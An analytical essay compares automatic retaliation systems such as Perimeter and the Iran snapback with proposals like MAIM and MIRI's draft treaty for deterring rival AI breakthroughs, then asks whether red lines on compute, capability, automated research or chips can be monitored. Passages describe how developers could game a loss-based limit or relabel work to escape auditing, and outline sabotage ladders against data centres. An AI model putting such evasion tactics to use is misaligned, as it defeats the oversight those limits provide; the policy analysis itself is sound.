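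The best evidence for the Soviet Perimeter system is a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified this as a rehearsal in which the first missile broadcast the order that launched the second. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that Perimeter went on duty in 1985, with three officers underground and sensors measuring ground shock, light and air pressure. In a real war, its command missiles would have sent launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, even if their crews were dead.

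It is much less clear whether a human could stop Perimeter. Blair's 1993 account described an automatic launch if the top commanders were killed, while later accounts put an officer in the bunker who had to approve the launch. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports interviews in which some former Soviet officials suggested that the system might have been fully automatic, and others doubted that it was reliable or even fully deployed. According to Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for nuclear explosions and for working links to the general staff, and would pass launch authority to the officers in the bunker only if the links were dead. If he was right, the popular image of a computer that could end the world by itself is false, and Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation in which a machine checked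 the conditions.

In interviews quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another former official also said that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and Moscow was destroyed. This is probably the best argument for automating a response, because it could make a false alarm less dangerous. But it comes from people who helped build the system, and Blair notes that the Soviets also adopted launch on warning, the hasty policy Perimeter was supposed to make unnecessary.

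Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a joke in *Dr. Strangelove* about keeping such a machine secret. Secrecy mattered less if Perimeter's purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who knew it existed.

### The American "full nuclear response"

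American officials created a rigid nuclear response through standing orders, without any machine. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) publishes the record of a meeting about these orders, code-named "Furtherance". If an attack on the United States left the president dead or missing, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. A commander still had to decide that the conditions were met, but the orders had already set the size and targets of the response.

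The emergency orders included China because the 1960 nuclear war plan directed one massive attack against the whole Soviet bloc. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was unfair to attack China if it had done nothing. Planners soon allowed the president to exclude individual countries, but the emergency orders were written for a situation in which he was dead and could not make that choice. Apparently nobody added an explicit exclusion to the orders themselves.

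On 14 October 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed changes to commanders' orders, according to *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). Commanders would strike either the Soviet Union or China, not both, and could limit their response, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and President Johnson approved them the next day.

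Burr connects the decision to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which meant that an all-out American response would bring devastating retaliation. McNamara had wanted more flexible nuclear plans for years, and Burr could not establish why the decision took so long. Secrecy may have contributed. Officials writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command were among the people best placed to notice the problem, but the orders were so sensitive that even they could not discuss them freely.

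### The Iran sanctions snapback

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The Council's five permanent members can each veto a resolution, so Russia or China could normally have blocked any attempt to punish Iran for breaking the deal. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on continuing the relief instead of on restoring the sanctions, as UN News (2025) explains. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance," and the Council then had 30 days to hold that vote. If the vote failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions returned automatically and no permanent member could block them.

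France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the 19 September vote as four in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

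The rule worked as written, but it could not make other governments accept the result. Russia insisted that "there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), and Iran called the process void. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran also moved to suspend a new inspection agreement. Suspending it risked leaving the Europeans with less information about Iran's nuclear programme. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel monitoring the sanctions, even though 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

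### What makes an automatic rule tolerable?

| Case | Can leaders undo the response? | Time to reconsider | Who can stop it | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mobilization, 1914 | Only before the invasion | Hours or days | The Kaiser | No |
| Perimeter | No | Unknown, probably very short | Duty officers, on most accounts | No |
| "Full nuclear response" before October 1968 | No | None guaranteed | The commander | No |
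| Iran snapback | Yes, with a new Council resolution | 30 days | A Council majority, if no permanent member vetoes | Yes |

Reversibility matters most, because it determines how much damage a mistake can do. The Security Council can lift sanctions imposed by mistake, so it was reasonable to give Russia and China no veto over the snapback. Even so, any permanent member could block the resolution to lift them, and some of the economic harm would remain. A human veto is essential for a nuclear launch, but it offers little protection if the person holding it has no good alternative to launching. Under the old Furtherance orders, for example, a commander could only launch everything or disobey.

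Delay helps only if someone can use the time. The 30 days gave Iran a chance to bargain, even though the talks failed, whereas Germany's twelve-hour ultimatum gave Russia almost no chance. If the terms are public, a rival knows what to avoid and outsiders can find mistakes, but disputes can still arise. Two years after leaving the deal, the United States claimed in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that it still had the right to trigger the snapback. Most Council members rejected the claim.

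These cases favour automating mild responses to a rival's AI breakthrough, such as an emergency meeting or a temporary halt to chip exports. A cyberattack on a laboratory is much less suitable for automation, because the attacker may be unable to limit or reverse its effects, and the terms of the automatic response would probably be secret. The trigger would also be less reliable, because intelligence recursion has no physical signature like the explosions that Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect.

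Expiry dates can encourage governments to use a rule before it lapses. The European governments would have lost the snapback on 18 October 2025, and they triggered it seven weeks earlier. An official whose authority to disrupt a rival's AI project was about to lapse could face the same pressure, with weaker evidence and an irreversible response.

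## Who has proposed red lines and escalation ladders for AI, and how far do they go?

The main proposals for answering a rival's AI breakthrough call for governments to prepare plans, declare red lines and agree on escalation ladders. One draft treaty would give its members permission in advance to use force. None of the proposals calls for a government to pre-delegate an attack or let one start automatically, and political leaders would still decide each time whether to attack.

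### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it, because a rival in control could build weapons that nobody else could match, and an uncontrolled AI could itself threaten everyone. They expected governments to sabotage the project before finding out which would happen.

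Such a threat has to overcome a strong temptation to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states each get 3 points if neither races to build highly capable AI, and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The points only rank the outcomes, but each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. If a state expected sabotage to reduce its 4 to less than 3, it would no longer gain by racing against a rival that held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves think racing is in nobody's interest and prefer cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence.

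Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states could carry out the threat because leading AI projects are easy targets. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The original proposal's example ladder runs from espionage through sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state would start with the mildest steps and escalate only if the rival continued, so each step would serve as a warning of harsher ones. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the range to nuclear strikes, but thinks China would be far less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

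The clearest red line in MAIM is intelligence recursion, although critics doubt that anyone could tell exactly when a rival had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think every line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

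MAIM also includes measures to make sabotage less likely. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond, and would tie those responses to specific national security interests. They would develop ways to check on each other, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They would avoid protecting their own projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

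MAIM combines a declared red line with an escalation ladder, which places it between a contingency plan and an automatic trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to prepare attacks on foreign data centres well in advance, and say this is already part of those units' job. But this preparation does not give anyone the authority to launch an attack.

Delaney points out that readers had confused two claims in the original proposal. One is a prediction that the danger of sabotage will stop any state from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that states maintain this danger so that they all advance slowly together. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

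### Can a bid for superintelligence be an act of war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance through superintelligence. They argue that such a bid can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

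They accept that most people do not yet see it this way. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that training AI is a normal, legitimate activity, whereas almost everyone would regard a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change to fit strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

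A rival government cannot tell from the automation alone why a company is automating its research. The company might only want to sell better products, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. The rival could therefore treat an American company's commercial plans as preparation for war, even if nobody in Washington intended to dominate anyone.

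Official American statements might strengthen that suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They also quote the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. The United States could win without subjugating the loser, but a government that already feared an American breakthrough might not count on that.

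### A draft treaty that permits force

MAIM would let states keep developing AI as long as none of them bid for dominance. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a much broader limit: a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, enforced by airstrikes on data centres if necessary.

MIRI researchers later drafted a treaty with a similar aim and a more gradual response, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those that used more than 10²². Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were already slightly above the upper limit in 2025. Members would also restrict research that could lead to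 superintelligence, and move into monitored facilities any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the treaty provides for a graduated response:

1. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the treaty's Executive Council agrees to an inspection, the state must give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours.
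3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI facilities. Members can also take them against countries outside the treaty.

A member would need credible evidence before taking a Protective Action, and the action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, although it could delay this explanation for security reasons. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions. Abecassis, one of the drafters, calls the arrangement a "defensive military coalition".

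Members are supposed to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, but they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A rival's sudden breakthrough would almost certainly qualify, so members could skip the steps when a mistaken attack was most likely.

The Council's voting rule creates another problem. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council would act by unanimous consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own laboratories, and presumably a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. But no member would need the Council's approval to attack. If China suspected an American laboratory, it might find it easier under the treaty to sabotage the laboratory than to have it inspected. An American veto could look like evidence of guilt, however,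 so the United States would have some reason to allow the inspection.

The treaty would work roughly like a standing authority between states. Each government would still choose whether to act, and its domestic law would determine who could give the order. The drafters say similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. They made it explicit because they thought clarity would strengthen deterrence and help prevent misuse.

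Scher and colleagues also save time differently from the Cold War planners. They set deadlines that make the suspected state answer quickly, rather than making a decision before the crisis. Their five-day limit is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and they hope it is short enough for members to wait for a ruling before they attack.

The draft does delegate some milder powers. The head of the treaty's technical body could change key limits in an emergency for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. The technical body could also pause a monitored training run if it found something alarming. Officials could easily reverse either step, and the states affected would already have agreed to the supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as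 sharing information about AI hardware.

### Plans for a breakthrough

Other writers want governments to prepare without committing to anything. Examples include Chan and colleagues' call for emergency response plans and Mitre's advice to Congress. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) asks national security leaders to have strategic plans they can adapt to sudden events. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers governments a structured way to make decisions about new AI capabilities for cyberattack, and recommends more war games and wider access to AI experts.

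In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the American government has taken over the development of advanced AI. A "Geopolitics Division" would follow rivals' progress and write detailed plans for several crises, including a rival's development of human-level AI and a threat of military action against the American project.

Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends an emergency reporting channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. Within a year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposed channel would carry warnings about the project's own AI systems, but officials could use a similar one to get news of a foreign breakthrough hours sooner, without giving any subordinate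 the power to attack.

The most aggressive plans are the "contingency war plans" Delaney suggests for supporters of MAIM. These would give leaders better options if they suddenly decided to halt a rival's AI development, a kind of choice the Kaiser lacked in August 1914. Such plans can also make war seem more manageable than it is, but they leave the decision with the leaders.

| Proposal | Red line | Most severe response | Place on the scale |
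|---|---|---|---|
| Government response plans | Usually none | Depends on the plan, up to war in Delaney's version | Plan on the shelf |
| MAIM | Intelligence recursion, with other lines less precise | Physical strikes on data centres | Declared red line with a ladder |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | A banned training run | Airstrike | Declared red line |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Numerical limits on training and chips, plus limits on research | Military attack on AI facilities | Similar to standing authority |

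Wildeford and Delaney describe a firmer commitment, though one meant to defend a country's own AI projects. Instead of accepting MAIM, the United States could commit in advance to "massive retaliation" against anyone who attacked its AI projects, while also protecting them and making their progress harder to observe. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The threat would be public, but retaliation would not be automatic because the president would still have to carry it out.

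### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would work even if the rival believed it. The rival would have to halt its AI programme if it gave in, and might have the programme sabotaged if it didn't. Both outcomes involve what they call "loss of the program", so the rival might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Similarly, one of the seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* is that the threatened harm must outweigh the potential gains.

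The objection depends on *W*, the value of the AI work that the state could keep if it stayed on the safe side of the red line. Let *V* be the value of a successful bid for dominance and *s* the chance that sabotage defeats it. The bid is worth (1 − *s*)*V* on average, so the state does better to hold back only if *W* is larger. Rehman and colleagues in effect assume that *W* is zero. In that case, the threat of sabotage fails to deter unless sabotage is certain to succeed or does harm beyond ending the programme.

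But MAIM's main red line covers fully automated research, so a state could respect it and keep much of its AI industry. If sabotage had an 80% chance of success, the state would do better to hold back as long as the work it could keep was worth more than a fifth of a successful bid. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that linking sabotage to especially risky methods would encourage a rival to choose safer ones.

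The calculation also shows a weakness in MAIM. The more valuable a state expects dominance to be, the larger *V* is and the less the threat deters it. The belief that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance gives a state reason to sabotage its rival's project, but it also gives the rival reason to go ahead despite the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Each step up the ladder would show that other states were serious, and a rival that rejected every demand for openness would reveal its hostile intentions. They do not believe that any state would continue at all costs if it expected such a response. Much of this reply defends MAIM as a way to delay a bid rather than prevent one. Delay could be valuable if governments used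 it to negotiate. Otherwise, the other states would eventually have to attack more severely or back down.

The saboteur also has reason to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. Sabotage works by disabling the project, so the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who had carried it out. This is a good answer to the complaint that cyberattacks are hard to trace, but it does not remove the fear of retaliation, especially for missile strikes, whose origin would be obvious.

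### What if cyberattacks stopped working?

A state that wanted to avoid open war would prefer the lower rungs of the ladder, but those rungs depend on the rival's weak security. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. Rivals could then see more of each other's work and disrupt it with cyberattacks, which would make physical strikes less likely. If a state made its laboratories almost impossible to hack, a rival determined to stop them might have few options left except missiles.

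In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state facing a well-protected and widely dispersed AI industry would have no believable threat between espionage and nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting an AI project against every kind of sabotage would take a long time and make the project much less competitive. They want states to refrain from such protection. If a state protected its project anyway and rejected demands for transparency and negotiation, the others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could consider "sober next steps". The point about time and competitiveness is strong in the short term, but the reply does not restore the missing rungs of the escalation ladder,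 because the next steps against a project that nobody could hack would presumably be physical.

Protection is also poor evidence of hostile intent. A government might want better security to stop criminals or spies from stealing a dangerous model, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Several RAND researchers recommend the protection that MAIM discourages. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making AI systems more resilient. If the United States followed this advice while China believed in MAIM, China could mistake defensive measures for preparations to seek AI dominance.

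### How likely is sabotage to slow AI?

Delaney estimated the chance by imagining that the United States leads in AI and China must decide whether to interfere. The argument has three premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and its officials may dismiss such predictions as futuristic |
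| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American hawks may prevail, or research may continue in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two alone imply a 42% chance of that delay. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. The inputs are one analyst's judgements. Raising all three by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering them all by ten would give 15%.

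The first premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr says that, according to most reports on official thinking, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon. They view the competition as gradual and think the use and spread of AI matter as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

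For now, these views give China little reason to attack American AI projects or to negotiate red lines or an escalation ladder. Delaney warns that if the sceptics are wrong, American superintelligence could take China by surprise. Chinese leaders would then have to choose a response without agreed limits, and American leaders would have to guess how far China was prepared to go.

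## Can a red line for AI be defined clearly enough to act on?

A government that wants to deter a rival has to tell it what not to do, and then has to notice if the rival does it anyway. In an essay on MAIM for MIRI, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
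3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the red line itself, and Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that it has no line that meets them. He also warns of "salami slicing," in which a rival advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response.

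Governments could draw a red line at four main places. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Red line | Possible wording | How another state would check | How a rival could creep towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run | Find training methods that need fewer operations |
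| Measured capability | Nobody builds a model that can break into well-defended military networks without human help | Test the model or obtain the developer's results | Stop just short, then add better tools and further training |
| Automated AI research | Nobody lets AI systems design and train their successors without human direction | Inspect the laboratory's records of who did the work | Hand over one task at a time and keep people as nominal supervisors |
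| Concentration of chips | Nobody gathers more than 100,000 advanced AI chips at one site without inspection | Use satellite images, electricity consumption and sales records | Build several sites just under the limit, or install faster chips |

### Training compute

A compute limit is easy to communicate because it is a single number, but it is harder to check whether a rival has crossed it. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. A foreign intelligence agency could perhaps estimate the number of chips from the size of the building and its power supply. It would have to guess how efficiently the chips ran, and whether they spent those months training one model, training several or serving customers.

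Outside estimates of training compute have been wrong by a wide margin. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he thought several of them had probably used less than a third of that. If 10²⁶ had been a red line, a rival relying on his earlier estimate would have accused Anthropic of crossing it with models that were probably below it.

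The disclosure is also relevant to Abecassis's first condition, because some models under 10²⁶ advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to backslashN, this was bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶.

Nesov's figures show how a fixed limit on computation can become too loose as methods improve. Suppose a leading model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods have since made each operation three times as effective. A developer could now match that model with 10²⁶ operations. A red line at 2 × 10²⁶ would have ruled out the original model but would allow an equally capable one today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to know how good the rival's secret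 methods were to decide by how much.

### Measured capability

Governments mostly fear what a model can do, so a red line based on capability tracks the danger more closely. AI companies already set such lines for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a company can have novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without.

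A foreign government cannot run that test without access to the model. Abecassis adds that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, so a state could cross the line without meaning to. A model can also improve after its developer has tested it, through further training or better tools.

One simpler idea is to use a general measure of progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model skills such as solving problems and writing code.

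Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. On a similar index kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 represents roughly a year and a half of progress, yet a limit on loss would not have distinguished the two models.

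Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss (its error in predicting ordinary text) would be infinite, so it would appear far from the limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a slowdown, because auditors could improve it over time. They also point out that a company could respect the limit while accumulating better training methods, then use them all at once. A rival watching only the loss would see no change until then.

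A red line drawn around one model has a similar weakness, because work can move to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and confined work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59% over the following week. Researchers moved much of that work to other models, and the added computing power for those models offset about 85% of the decline.

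It is also hard to tell when capabilities have jumped. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one degree always means the same increase in heat. By one estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's pretraining loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Whether a government declared a breakthrough might therefore have depended on whether it tracked loss or test scores.

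Statistical evidence can also arrive late. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The first reasoning model had come out 19 months earlier. More recent tests by METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggest that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

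### Automated AI research

MAIM's main red line is intelligence recursion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes on this point, "We are not there yet." In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause. By their own accounts, neither company has crossed a red line set at full automation of AI research.

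A line drawn at "mostly automated" is harder to define clearly, because AI agents' success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

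If the red line were the point at which AI does more than half of the work, the answer would depend on how a government measured the work:

| Measure | Latest figure in the companies' reports | Is AI doing more than half? |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% (May 2026) | Yes |
| Working time in OpenAI's research organization | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (August 2026) | Yes, about 76% |
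| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Agents completed 46% unaided (October 2026) | Nearly |
| All research and development at Anthropic | AI completed 26% with only high-level supervision (August 2026) | No |
| Choosing what to research | People do this at both companies | No |

The measures that suggest a red line has been crossed are the weakest. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates productivity. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that even a large gain in engineering speeds up AI progress much less, because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from using more chips and data.

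A government could try to avoid these disputes by watching for faster AI progress, the result of automation, but the evidence on that conflicts too. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's tests show its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Google DeepMind has also given differing accounts. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up from AI. The following month, in an interview published by The News International, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

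A laboratory can also easily automate its research in small steps, none of which clearly crosses a red line. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months without any single event that a rival could have called a crossing. A laboratory could also give people only a few seconds to approve each decision and claim that humans were still directing the work. OpenAI's announced goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision," so even that system might be permitted.

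All these figures come from companies that chose to publish them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic gave METR some of that evidence, but it would have no reason to give it to a hostile government.

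Better records would help if the rival cooperated. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every task its chips perform, so that auditors can calculate how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Someone would still have to decide which tasks count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and prefer to count too much rather than too little, because companies may relabel their work. That is sensible for limiting the pace of AI development, where a mistake slows some harmless research, but the same mistake could start a war if it triggered an order to sabotage a rival.

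Abecassis argues that MAIM's approach to inspection is circular. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to make rivals open their laboratories, but they need that access to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so other states would have time to respond. If waiting for a recursion to begin left too little time, they add, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They may be right about the timing, but that leaves open how a state would obtain the first inspection from a rival that refused.

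### Chips and factories

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A state cannot train a leading model without a large supply of chips, whatever it calls the work. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. A chip limit therefore comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

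A red line set at a fixed number of chips can still become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 80% more agent work than a year before. A rival could stay under the limit and still greatly increase its automated research by replacing old chips with better ones. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that rivals can see and disrupt AI projects today largely because leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, and they warn that this could change.

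Governments would also have to decide where to set the compute limit now that both the United States and China have large data centres. A limit below current levels, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would require the rival to give up facilities it already has or open them to inspection. A limit above current levels would permit everything the rival can do today, which may be enough for a breakthrough if better methods keep reducing the compute required.

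The main drawback of an early line is that it prohibits much harmless activity, since companies use the same chips to serve customers. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits. An early line may also weaken the threat, because few rivals would believe that a leader would risk war over a half-built chip factory. A threat to disrupt a laboratory where machines were redesigning themselves might be more believable. In Abecassis's terms, moving the line earlier makes conditions 1 to 3 easier to meet and condition 5 harder.

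### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, but they do not think every line has to be precise. They think states could start with an approximate line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from a mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far. They compare this approach with law, where judges apply deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and people still change their behaviour. They consider tax law, which avoids such words, unusually fragile.

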